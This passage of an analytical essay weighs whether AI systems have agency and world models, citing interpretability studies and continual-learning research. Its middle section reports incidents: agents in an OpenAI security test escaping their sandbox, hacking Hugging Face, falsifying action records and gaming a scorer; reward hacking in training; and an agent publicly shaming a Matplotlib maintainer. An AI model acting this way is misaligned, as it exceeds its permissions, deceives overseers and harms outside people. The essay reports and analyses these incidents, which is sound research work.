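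Evidence of thick agency would have to come from models departing from their task, and some models in the experiments did so when they skipped measurements, picked up a useless key, or chose the shorter of two tedious lists. But the key hardly ever stopped GPT-OSS-20B from reaching its goal, so the model gave up almost nothing to get it. Wang and colleagues let the models choose between the two lists, so picking the shorter one doesn't show that they would refuse the longer one. A stricter experiment would assign the long list, offer no alternative, and record whether the model objects, whether it gives the same reasons when the request is reworded, and whether it keeps objecting when doing the work would earn it something else it prefers.

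## Experiments on whether models represent the world and its causes

Arghal and colleagues could read a rough map of the grid from their model's activity, but they could not show that the model used the map to navigate. This matters for Pearl's charge of model-blindness, because a network might contain a good deal of information about the world and still produce its output without using it.

### Reading a network and altering it

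Inside a language model, each token becomes a long list of numbers, its activations, which every layer of the network updates. Suppose the text so far is "The keys to the cabinet". The next word should be "are", because the keys are plural, even though the nearest noun is singular. To find out whether a model represents the number of the subject, researchers collect the activations h for many sentences in which they know the answer, and train a probe on them. The simplest kind computes

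score = w · h + b,

where training chooses the weights w and the constant b so that the score is positive for plural subjects and negative for singular ones. If the probe also works on sentences it was not trained on, the activations contain the information.

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call this the information condition for representation. They add a use condition, that the information must also guide what the network does next. Researchers test this by removing information about whether the subject is singular or plural from the activations, leaving everything else as it was, and seeing which verb the model produces. Lasri and colleagues did this in 2022 and found that models became worse at matching verbs to subjects.

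A representation must also be able to be wrong. Suppose a model writes "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". If the probe decodes "singular" from the activations, and pushing them towards "plural" makes the model write "are", then the model probably made the mistake because it represented the subject as singular, not because it failed to apply the grammar. Millière and Buckner think such evidence could be overturned, since we still need a theory of what the activations are supposed to track.

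### A board inside a network

In the best-known use of these methods, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network, Othello-GPT, only on transcripts of the board game Othello, with no picture of the board or list of rules. Each transcript lists the squares, at most 60, where two players took turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes could read the contents of each square from the network's activations. When researchers altered the activations to represent one disc as the other player's, the network predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board. Othello-GPT therefore met both of Millière and Buckner's conditions.

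Later studies suggested that Othello-GPT works out the board using what researchers call a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single procedure. These heuristics are many local rules that sometimes conflict but together usually give the right answer. There is also no evidence that the network plays out several moves in advance to look for a win. Millière and Buckner conclude that it has a world model in a minimal sense, because its success depends on internal states whose relations mirror those on the board. They leave open whether it meets stricter definitions, which require a model that is consistent throughout, or one that the system can run forward to compare possible futures.

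### Words chosen in advance

There is evidence that a language model can look beyond the next token, even though pre-training rewards it only for predicting that token. Rhyming verse is a convenient test, because a writer who has not thought of the rhyme by the middle of a line may have trouble finishing it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line ending in "grab it" and found that the model represented the word "rabbit" before it had written any of the second line. When they suppressed that representation, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead.

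Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, extended this to many kinds of unspoken intermediate step. Their method, the Jacobian lens, looks for the internal patterns that dispose a model to say a given word at some point. For each layer ℓ they computed

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ,

which measures how much a small change in that layer's activations would change the final layer, at the same position or a later one. The average runs over a thousand texts, so that the result reflects a general disposition to say the word and not its role in one particular sentence. Combining J_ℓ with the step that turns the final layer into word scores gives one direction in the activations for each word.

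Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. "Spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the researchers used the lens to find it in the middle layers. When they replaced the "spider" component of the activations with an "ant" component and left the rest unchanged, the answer became 6.

They did the same with a couplet. After "The soldier marched into the night," the lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, which the model completed as "Prepared to face the coming fight." When they replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead. The change from "coming" to "morning" shows that the planned rhyme influenced the word before it. The probes in the grid study did not supply this kind of causal evidence.

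On 50 factual questions with one unspoken step, such swaps produced the expected new answer in 54 per cent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17 per cent. The model therefore seems to identify the animal first and the number of legs afterwards, which makes it less likely that the swaps work only because the pattern for "spider" contains some of the pattern for "8".

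In another experiment relevant to the idea of a bag of separate rules, researchers replaced "France" with "China" in the same way for every question, and the model then gave China's capital, language and continent. This suggests that several processes use one shared representation of the country. But only 76 of 192 swaps involving countries, months, animals and number words succeeded, rising to 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. The swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Most failures occurred where the lens had hardly detected the original concept, which could mean that the model uses no shared representation there or that the lens missed it. The lens is limited to concepts that correspond to a single token.

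The same study shows that a probe alone can mislead, because it can find a representation that the model doesn't use for the task at hand. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the word "Spanish" was readable from its activations whatever task came next. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the activations made the model name Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for an author who wrote in the passage's language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

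All of this evidence comes from Anthropic's research on its own models, whose weights outsiders cannot inspect. *J-Space*, an independent explanation of the method, does reproduce a small example on an open model. Anthropic's results count against one argument for blindness, that a trained model lacks foresight because the training process does. Gradient descent takes only local steps, yet it produced a network that selects the end of a line before the middle. The foresight is modest, because couplets are common in training text and the plan covers a few words.

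### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses and could predict their positions very well, but could not explain why they move that way. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation explained why, and it also applied to questions that have nothing to do with planets. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

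The researchers simulated ten million solar systems and recorded each one as a sequence of positions, rounding each coordinate to one of 7,000 values. They then trained a network with 109 million weights to predict the next position. For solar systems not in its training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation.

To find out what the model had learned, the researchers trained it a little further on a new task and observed how it generalised, rather than probing its activations. They reasoned that someone who understands gravity needs only a few examples to work out a related quantity. They call this method an inductive bias probe. They also used it on Othello, where its logic is easiest to see. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. The researchers assigned each board a random label, 0 or 1, trained the network on 100 labelled sequences,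 and looked at its predictions for others. A network that represents the board should give the same label to sequences that end in the same board, and should often give different labels to sequences that end in different boards.

For orbits, the new task was the force on the planet, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. After training on the true force at 1 per cent of the points in our own solar system, the network still predicted the other forces badly. The researchers next trained it on the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and had a program search for the formula that best described its predictions. They repeated the search on five samples and got five different formulas, all wrong. One was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁), and another did not contain the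 distance at all. A simple comparison method that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

The search returns a formula for any input, so the five unrelated formulas mean that the network's predictions followed no simple law, not that it had learned five different laws. The comparison was also a little unfair. The force on a planet depends on its mass, which the comparison method was given directly. The network's training data held almost no information about that mass, because a planet's mass barely affects its own orbit. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by giving the network two true forces from every system in the test, and by repeating the study with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose orbits do reveal both masses. The resulting formula was still wrong.

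The Othello results are mixed. Training on 20 million games made a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, no more likely to treat identical boards alike, and less likely to tell different boards apart. But it also raised the network's accuracy from 75 to 96 per cent when learning which player had more discs, which suggests it had learned something about the board. When Vafa and colleagues trained networks to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions often contained errors that left the set of legal moves unchanged. The researchers suggest that the networks had learned little more about the board than they needed to predict moves.

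### From Kepler to Newton

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the orbit network failed because of how Vafa and colleagues set it up. Rounding each coordinate to one of 7,000 tokens removes the information that token 3,500 lies next to token 3,501, so the network has to learn this for every pair of neighbours. Liu and colleagues examined the published network and found that it had done so only roughly, which made it unlikely to find a law that depends on distance. The best linear probe for a position captured about 86 per cent of the variation, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds.

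They therefore gave their network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. At first this made long predictions worse, because small errors built up until the simulated planet fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the past positions during training taught the network to correct for such errors, and it then beat networks that used tokens, regardless of the amount of training data.

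It was still Kepler's kind of model, though. With 100 past positions available, probes could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. Liu and colleagues then restricted the network to the last two positions. For short time steps, Newton's laws imply that

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

Two points are too few to fit an ellipse, so the network has to work out the acceleration. The probes now gave the opposite result:

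| Positions the network could use | Variation in the force captured | Variation in the ellipse captured |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 90% | 99.8% |
| 2 | 99.9% | About 90% |

This rebuts the stronger reading of the orbit study, that this type of network cannot represent forces. But Liu and colleagues had to know that two positions would be enough, which is much of what Newton discovered. They also gave every sun the same mass, so the force depended only on position. And they used probes but did not intervene on the network to test whether it used the information the probes detected.

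The network with 100 positions predicted orbits more accurately than the one with two, because fitting a whole ellipse averages out noise. This is the experiment's most useful result for Pearl's argument. It implies that training that rewards only accurate prediction would favour Kepler's model over Newton's. The drawback would appear only if someone changed the system, for example by doubling the mass of the sun halfway through an orbit. The old ellipse would then predict the planet's path poorly, while the law of gravity would still hold.

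### Recalling a cause and finding one

Language models have read Newton's law many times, so stating it correctly shows only that they remember it. Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test that required more than memory. They gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions relative to the sun at 450 moments, and an "outcome" for ten of those moments. The models had to fill in the remaining outcomes without being told that each one was the size of the force.

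Anyone who suspected gravity would have found this easy. In the sample prompt, the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01) when the outcome is 0.0000291. The squared distance from the sun is 26.06² + 7.01² ≈ 728, and multiplying this by the outcome gives 0.0212. If the outcome is a gravitational force, this product should be the same at every moment, so dividing 0.0212 by the squared distance gives all the missing values. Most of the models' predictions were nevertheless poor. The test dates from mid-2025 and covered only five solar systems, and a model might have guessed the law but made an error somewhere in hundreds of calculations. Still, the test can distinguish being able to state a law from noticing that it applies, which most questions about familiar causes can't.

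Familiar questions can also make a model look better or worse than it is. Millière and Buckner note that models capable of advanced mathematics have failed on small variations of trick questions, such as whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. A model trained on the standard puzzle may give the standard answer to a version that needs a different one. People make related mistakes, such as accepting an invalid argument more readily when they believe its conclusion. A convincing test of causal reasoning in either models or people needs a system whose workings nobody has described in advance.

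In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Lampinen and colleagues trained agents only to imitate recordings of an expert, who first experimented with a set of variables to learn which affected which, then used the result to reach a goal. In the test, the agents could act for the first time, and the variables were connected in ways that the recordings had never shown. The agents ran their own experiments and used the links they found. A language model could also learn the strategy from a few worked examples in its prompt, if these came with explanations.

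The result does not contradict the theorem about the ladder of causation. The agents could not have known the new links from the recordings, and they learned them by intervening. They had learned from the passive data how to discover such links. This weakens Fokoué's conclusion that a system trained on observations alone can never get beyond association, because that conclusion holds only while the system cannot act. GPT-6 Astra likewise learned unstated rules in the ARC-AGI-3 games by acting and checking its predictions.

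### Literal blindness

Some critics mean "blind" more literally. In *Vision language models are blind* (2024), Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues showed four leading models simple drawings and asked whether two circles overlapped, how often two lines crossed, or which letter in a word was circled. On average, the models answered fewer than 60 per cent of the questions correctly. All four are now several generations old, so these scores are no guide to what current models can see.

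Poor eyesight is a different failing from the one Pearl describes. Someone who miscounts crossing lines may still understand why planets orbit the sun, but the orbit network had exact coordinates and no understanding of gravity. Millière and Buckner report an argument that representing the world requires neither images nor a body. On this view, it depends on whether training selected internal states for getting facts about the world right. Training on human preferences may do this when the people giving feedback reward accuracy.

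### The charge that survives

Pearl's charge is wrong if it means that these networks contain only associations between one token and the next. Othello-GPT used an internal representation of a board it had never seen, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the concept of a spider when nobody had mentioned one. But Pearl was asking for a causal model, and representing facts, such as how many legs a spider has, does not amount to one.

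A narrower criticism still holds, namely that accurate prediction is no evidence that a system has found the cause of what it predicts. It applies fully to networks that learn only to continue records of a single process and cannot experiment, such as the orbit network of Vafa and colleagues, or an X-ray classifier that relies on hospital watermarks. Such a network may work for years and then fail when someone changes the process. Language models that only answer questions are in a better position because they were trained on other people's causal conclusions, but the test with unlabelled forces suggests that in 2025 they often could not apply those conclusions to raw data. The criticism is weakest against agents that can intervene and record what happened. Even for them, these experiments did not test counterfactuals, the top rung of Pearl's ladder.

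## What AI agents have done beyond their instructions

Experimenters choose a goal in advance and measure how well a model pursues it. Incidents, in which a model does something nobody meant to test, can reveal unexpected tendencies, but investigators have to reconstruct the conditions afterwards and have nothing to compare them with. Incidents are best treated like medical case reports, which establish that something can happen but not how often.

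### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test left the environment they were allowed to use, coordinated with one another and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI investigated, as did two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the three outside investigators learned in six days at OpenAI from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions.

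The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw. The agent must exploit the flaw and retrieve a piece of data, the "flag", to prove it succeeded. The instructions allowed it to use only that flaw and said that any other method would count as a failure. Many tasks were impossible under this rule. The test's creators put the share at 30 to 40 per cent, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898.

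OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure the models' full abilities.

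The 198 unsolved tasks make up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents seem to have turned to each other when the permitted route had failed. Extra time may explain part of the gap, since an agent stuck on an impossible task keeps running and has more chances to come across the board.

### Acting on a false belief

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right flag for any task without exploiting the flaw. Submitting it would have earned full marks. But they had read the research paper that describes ExploitGym, and they concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. Wijk and colleagues think the main purpose of the attack was to find out how this supposed scorer worked. They had AI agents label the reasons for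 joining that appeared in the transcripts of 100 agents from the busiest hour:

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under test | 25 |
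| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main reason for about 60 of them, and solutions or records of other attempts were the main reason for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions online, as Fortune (2026) also did in July. The two accounts are similar, because the record of an earlier attempt might contain a solution and reveal how the scoring worked.

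The agents' mistake is evidence of thin agency. The real scoring system gave them no reason to attack anyone, so someone who knew only how OpenAI scored the test would not have predicted the attack. Someone who assumed that the agents wanted to pass and expected a scorer to read their transcripts could have predicted much more of their behavior. For example, agents sometimes warned newcomers not to look at the flag for their own task, because having seen it would count against them. One agent that handed out much of the work hoped that Hugging Face's machines might be connected to the test, and it apparently lost interest in the attack when the others found no connection. Davidson's account explains such conduct by a desire and a false belief, and the conduct makes little sense without that belief.

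Most of this evidence is text the agents wrote, and a model's written reasoning may not be what caused its action. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had also falsified records of their actions, although all the cases the investigators found were small trials. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, did most of the analysis, and Wijk and colleagues warn that it often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. OpenAI set the period under investigation, could redact what it wished, and allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. The investigators took no payment, though they used free computing credits, and they state that with marked exceptions OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. The evidence for the break-in itself is stronger, because Hugging Face had disclosed it before OpenAI connected it with its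 own agents.

### Obedience, but to what?

In Social Europe, Fernandez Macias reads the incident as extreme obedience and therefore as proof that the agents had no goals of their own. The tasks were absurd, since many were impossible, but the agents kept working on them and broke out only to complete them. He argues that real agents would have questioned such tasks and probably refused them.

It is odd to call the agents obedient when they broke the main rule in their instructions. The transcripts contradict Fortune's suggestion that the models may not have considered what they did to be cheating. One agent noted that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." It put a passing score ahead of the rule, much as an agent might edit the shop's test instead of correcting the delivery charge. Because "task"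 can refer to either the score or the rule, OpenAI can call the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" and also describe them as a by-product of trying to solve those tasks.

The training records suggest that the preference for the score came from rewards for workarounds. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without access to the original. It found a way to copy the original and earned the reward. In another, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, although the website offered no way to set it. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time, and earned the reward. OpenAI found that both cheating and this kind of probing became more common as training went on.

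Fernandez Macias could therefore say that the agents obeyed the reward instead of the prompt, but then they served a goal that no human had wanted them to have. *Goals Without Authors*, from the AI safety research non-profit LawZero, attributes some goals of this kind to pre-training, because a model that learns from human writing may also pick up human aims such as staying alive. Reinforcement learning then pushes the model towards behaving as a coherent agent that plans how to achieve its goals. If that is right, a trained system can have goals that its makers caused but did not choose, and these goals fit neither "its own" nor "assigned by humans".

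### Agents that ended their own runs

Some agents gave up the chance to complete their own task to help others. Certain experiments could reveal information about the scorer but risked ruining the run of the agent that carried them out. The agents organising the work looked for volunteers, usually ones with little budget left, and sometimes pressured them heavily. One volunteer got permission to go ahead on condition that it accepted "permadeath".

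Fernandez Macias regards "sacrifice" as a figure of speech. He points out that agentic systems routinely start and stop copies of themselves, and that these models had learned in training to help each other. OpenAI likewise suspects that the use of improvised message boards came from training with an official collaboration tool. Many of the volunteers also had little to lose, because they had already seen the flag for their task and expected the scorer to fail them. One therefore concluded that its own "utility" was close to zero and that sacrifice was rational.

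Other agents found the choice harder. One promised to run an experiment that would probably make it fail its task, then tried to put it off for two hours. After another agent urged it to keep its word, it wrote that its "gut" was against throwing away its remaining budget, but that fairness favoured going ahead, and it apparently did. The agent that had originally proposed a way of learning about the scorer removed its own experiment minutes before submitting, because it judged that the risk to its task outweighed the benefit.

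These cases are a problem for Fernandez Macias's claim that such systems have "nothing to overcome". The original prompt contained no instruction to help other agents, and one agent remarked on this. The inclination to help competed with the assigned task, and different agents resolved the conflict differently. The evidence of loyalty is limited, however, since the labels mention helping others for only 21 of the 100 agents that joined the attack.

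### One refusal

Wijk and colleagues followed 533 agents that were already active on the board when the attack began, and more than 90 per cent joined the attack. Fernandez Macias writes that a minority refused on ethical grounds, but the investigators describe only one agent that refused completely, after identifying the activity as malicious. A second agent considered it a serious ethical risk to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines and declined to do so, but it went on using stolen credentials. A third asked the others for consent to email a researcher for access to a dataset. It dropped the idea after a fourth vetoed it because it would mean manipulating a real person.

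Agents rarely considered telling a human. A search of all the transcripts found three to six in which an agent considered it, and none followed through. One agent wrote that reporting was not its task, and another that there was no user to notify.

One refusal among hundreds of runs is roughly what random variation would produce, as Fernandez Macias says. A weak scruple that seldom outweighed the wish to pass would produce the same result. Running the same situation many times could separate these explanations, and OpenAI has done something close to that. It tested how often a model attacks systems outside its task during ExploitGym, and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the harness and instructions from OpenAI's products. The result is preliminary and comes from an interested company, and the test changed the harness and the instructions together.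 Even so, it suggests that the models' restraint depended mainly on their setting and not on a principle they carried between settings. That supports Fernandez Macias on thick agency but not on obedience, because ExploitGym's instructions also set a limit and the agents ignored it.

### What could separate the two readings

One Useful Thing's *Agency and Agents* draws nearly the opposite lesson from such incidents, emphasising that an agent can take a goal, plan, change the plan when it runs into trouble, and involve real people "without being asked". Chai and Railton explain why people would want this with the example of a driverless taxi, which would be useless if the passenger had to specify every turn. People instead supply the destination and the constraints, and let the car work out how to get there. On this view, artificial agents normally serve someone else's goal. A taxi that drove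 along the pavement to save time would still be an agent, though a dangerous one.

A reader of Planned Obsolescence, a blog where one of the investigators wrote about the attack, offered the simpler explanation that the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information or influencing the evaluator became useful ways to do so. Both sides could accept this explanation. Fernandez Macias already grants that these systems carry out complex tasks with a high degree of autonomy, and his opponents need not claim that the agents chose the test. On thin agency, the two sides mostly describe the same facts in different words.

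They differ over goals that do not serve the assignment. The agents that helped others after losing hope of a pass are the best candidates for having such goals, but OpenAI had trained the main model to collaborate. A better test would put a model without that training in the same position. If it also gave up its own chances to help other agents, collaboration training could not explain the behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to establish whether misbehaviour goes back to particular reinforcement learning runs, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the agent would have gone further in other circumstances. Wijk and colleagues could not examine any of this because their agreement with OpenAI did not cover it.

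Such findings would probably not persuade Fernandez Macias. If the untrained model helped others, he could say that it had absorbed the habit from human writing. If it refused an order every time, he could say that its developer had taught it to refuse. All the behaviour of a trained system depends on its training, so if dependence on training is enough to disqualify a goal, no behaviour could count against his view. In that case the Hugging Face incident could not count in favour of it either, and he would be wrong to say that the incident "demonstrates" a lack of agency, because that conclusion would follow from his definition alone.

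He makes one testable prediction, that real agents would have broken out in order to be free. His own criterion would favour calling a system an agent if, in most runs, it left its test, dropped the task, spent its remaining budget on something that neither its prompt nor its training rewards had encouraged, and resisted attempts to return it to the task. Nothing like this happened in July. The agents kept working for the score or for each other. Some accepted the end of their run, which would also be unexpected if their strongest goal were to survive.

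The opposing reading, by contrast, is too easily satisfied if it requires only subgoals that nobody set. A chess program may give up its queen without any programmer having suggested it. The case for the agents rests on their flexibility, since they changed course when a plan failed or a belief turned out to be wrong. Training matters here too, because agents had improvised message boards during training since May, which makes starting another in July less inventive than it first appears. It was still a new application of the habit, since OpenAI had erased the earlier board and the agents made the new one differently.

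### Agents without an assignment

If an agent with an assigned task can always be called obedient, one way to look for agency is to assign no task. In August 2026, The New York Times reported on agents that had access to email and permission to make their own decisions. According to a summary by El Balad, an Egyptian news site, one model was told that it was a fully autonomous system and should decide for itself what to do. It researched the nature of its own existence, found a philosopher's papers on machine consciousness, and sent the philosopher a long email about them. Later, someone showed it an Anthropic paper on how language models generate text, and it withdrew its claim to be conscious.

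People also change their minds after reading a good paper, so the reversal does not prove, as El Balad claims it does, that the agent had only been imitating human language. The reversal also concerns what the agent claimed about consciousness, whereas agency depends on what it was trying to do. Someone studying the philosophy of mind may abandon a thesis and keep working on the subject. It would be more informative to know whether the agent continued its project, and whether it would have objected to being asked to sort invoices instead.

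The choice of subject is also less surprising than it looks. When Wang and colleagues let models write about anything, most of the essays were contemplative. An instruction that calls a model autonomous may make it more likely to write this way. The philosopher Henry Shevlin, who had received a similar email from an agent earlier, told Fast Company Middle East that models tend to talk about consciousness because they learned from the writing of humans, who also talk about it. Futurism adds that nobody could rule out that a person had told the agent to write to him. Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, said the episode was still science fiction in a way, because chatbots can now write the genre fluently.

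An agent that chooses a topic when asked to is following an instruction, so these emails are weak evidence of thick agency. They still count slightly against the claim that language models have no direction apart from a prompt's content. The reported prompt named no subject, yet the agent chose one, found relevant papers and took several steps to contact their author. If other runs with differently worded prompts led to the same project, that would suggest a stable disposition. A single email that reached the newspapers can't show this, because newspapers rarely report on agents that do something ordinary.

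### The attack on a Matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the code library Matplotlib, rejected a code change submitted by an agent running on OpenClaw, a platform for personal AI assistants. Truthdig's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem* recounts that the agent then researched Shambaugh and published an attack on him on its blog. The agent presented a routine technical review as prejudice and tried to shame him into accepting the change.

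This agent seems to have had a definite aim, unlike the one that emailed a philosopher, and it was in ordinary use, unlike the agents in ExploitGym. If it was trying to get the code accepted, the post was another way to do so after the normal route had failed. Putting pressure on the reviewer is an unpleasant subgoal, but thin agency involves this kind of flexible step. It is not evidence of thick agency, because the agent was still pursuing its original contribution.

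How far the agent went beyond its instructions depends on how its operator had set it up. OpenClaw can give agents lasting memory and broad permissions, so instructions from weeks before could have shaped the post. The operator contacted Shambaugh anonymously and told him that the agent had acted on its own with little oversight. That may be true, but the operator had an obvious reason to say it, and an agent with little oversight can still have very aggressive instructions. If the operator had told the agent to fight every rejection, the post was roughly what they asked for, but if the instructions covered only writing code, the agent found the tactic without being told to.

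A bioethicist writing in Truthdig worries about "responsibility laundering", in which people blame an agent for what they set it up to do. To keep people accountable, the bioethicist proposes that every agent have a publicly named owner, a defined scope of permitted actions, and a traceable path from each action back to whoever authorised it. These records would also show whether an agent had invented a subgoal or carried out an order.

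## Whether systems can go on learning after training

The agent that attacked the Matplotlib maintainer may have retained instructions from weeks earlier, but the weights of its language model would not have changed since the model's release. Buckman's criticism that trained systems are slow to change is about those weights. Whether it also applies to the whole system depends on how much a model can gain from text that other software stores and gives back to it.

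Some of that text is the current conversation. A memory feature adds a summary of earlier conversations, and coding agents load files of instructions and notes at the start of each session. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches the web or a collection of documents and copies relevant passages into the prompt. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares the resulting system to a person with amnesia who relies on a diary but can hold a 300-page book in mind during a conversation. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that someone can delete a stored document that turns out to be harmful, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

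### Forgetting in a model with two weights

A very small model is enough to show why developers don't simply leave training switched on. It has two inputs and two weights:

answer = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂.

Both weights start at zero, and the model trains on the input (1, 1) with a target of 2. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its input, so the weights rise equally until both reach 1 and the model outputs 1 + 1 = 2.

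Next, the model trains only on the input (1, 0), with a target of 3. Because x₂ is zero, w₂ has no effect on the error and stays at 1, while w₁ rises to 3. The model now outputs 3 for (1, 0), but its output for (1, 1) has risen from 2 to 4.

The model could have produced both answers with the weights (3, −1), which give 3 for (1, 0) and 3 − 1 = 2 for (1, 1). In this small example of catastrophic forgetting, gradient descent did not reach those weights because nothing in the new data penalised losing the old answer.

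Rehearsal solves the problem in this example. If training alternates between the two inputs, staying on each until the answer is right, the answer to (1, 1) after each return to (1, 0) goes from 4 to 3, then 2.5, then 2.25, and approaches 2 as the weights approach (3, −1). But rehearsal needs the old data, which for a language model is a large part of the internet. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) reports that the most common way to add a lot of new data is to discard the old network and train a new one from scratch on all the data, old and new, which can cost millions of dollars.

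### Networks that stop learning

A network may also lose plasticity, which means it becomes worse at learning new things. Dohare and colleagues showed that this often happens to standard deep networks. The two-weight model forgets, but it can always learn the next example, and *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) proves that linear models in general keep their ability to learn through a sequence of tasks.

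The experiment used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, to make a long series of equally difficult tasks. In each task, a network had to tell two kinds of thing apart, such as cats and houses. It trained on 1,200 pictures, going through them 250 times, and was then tested on 200 others before moving on to a new pair. Since the tasks did not get harder, a falling score would mean the network was getting worse at learning.

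On early tasks, the network classified up to 88 per cent of the test pictures correctly. By the 2,000th task, it did little better than a linear network, and with some settings worse. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports a fall from 89 to 77 per cent.

The failure was more dramatic in reinforcement learning, where a simulated ant-like robot learned to walk. Its performance improved for about 3 million training steps and then collapsed, although its surroundings had not changed. After 20 million steps, it failed every attempt. Many units in its networks had become dormant, meaning that they almost never responded to any input, and others had become redundant.

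Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, replaces a few of the least useful units as training goes on. For each unit, the software keeps a running score:

new score = 0.99 × old score + 0.01 × |output| × sum of |outgoing weights|.

A unit scores low if it hardly responds or if the rest of the network hardly uses its response. The software occasionally gives the lowest-scoring unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the change does not disturb what the network already does. It then protects the new unit from removal until it has had time to become useful. In one experiment, this replaced about one unit in a layer of 512 every 200 updates, and the networks kept their ability to learn for as long as the researchers trained them. Simpler methods that kept the weights small also helped in many cases.

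This result also bears on the claim that machine learning systems are blind. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* noted that training has no built-in way to add new variation. Continual backpropagation adds this missing variation blindly, with no information about which new units will be useful, and the networks learned for longer because of it.

It is unclear how much of this applies to language models. Dohare and colleagues wrote that a systematic study with them would cost too much, and that plasticity loss may not occur when the number of tasks is small. A language model that is updated only a few times, rather than trained on 2,000 tasks, may therefore not lose plasticity.

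### Updating language models

More recent experiments did update language models, though small ones. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (Öncel, Ali and colleagues, 2026) continued the pre-training of six models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, on web pages collected after their original training data ended. The researchers then asked the models questions drawn from daily news.

Five of the six models improved on events after the original cutoff, and five of the six also improved on events before it. Their average accuracy on thirteen general tests stayed within one percentage point of where it had been. This is good evidence against the view that new training inevitably ruins old abilities, but the averages conceal many individual changes. On true-or-false questions about events before the cutoff, the answers changed as follows:

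| Model | Wrong answers that became right | Right answers that became wrong | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 26.0% | 9.3% | +16.7 |
| OLMo2-1B | 20.0% | 12.3% | +7.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.2% | 8.5% | −0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7.7% | 10.2% | −2.5 |

Some of these changes must be due to chance, since a model that guesses will change many of its answers after any retraining. Others are probably real losses offset by gains elsewhere.

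Rehearsal probably kept the losses from being larger. Between 60 and 70 per cent of the web addresses in the new data had appeared in an earlier collection, so the training repeated a lot of old material, much as switching between (1, 1) and (1, 0) does. Updating a model on a fresh collection of web pages includes this rehearsal automatically, but training it on one user's corrections does not.

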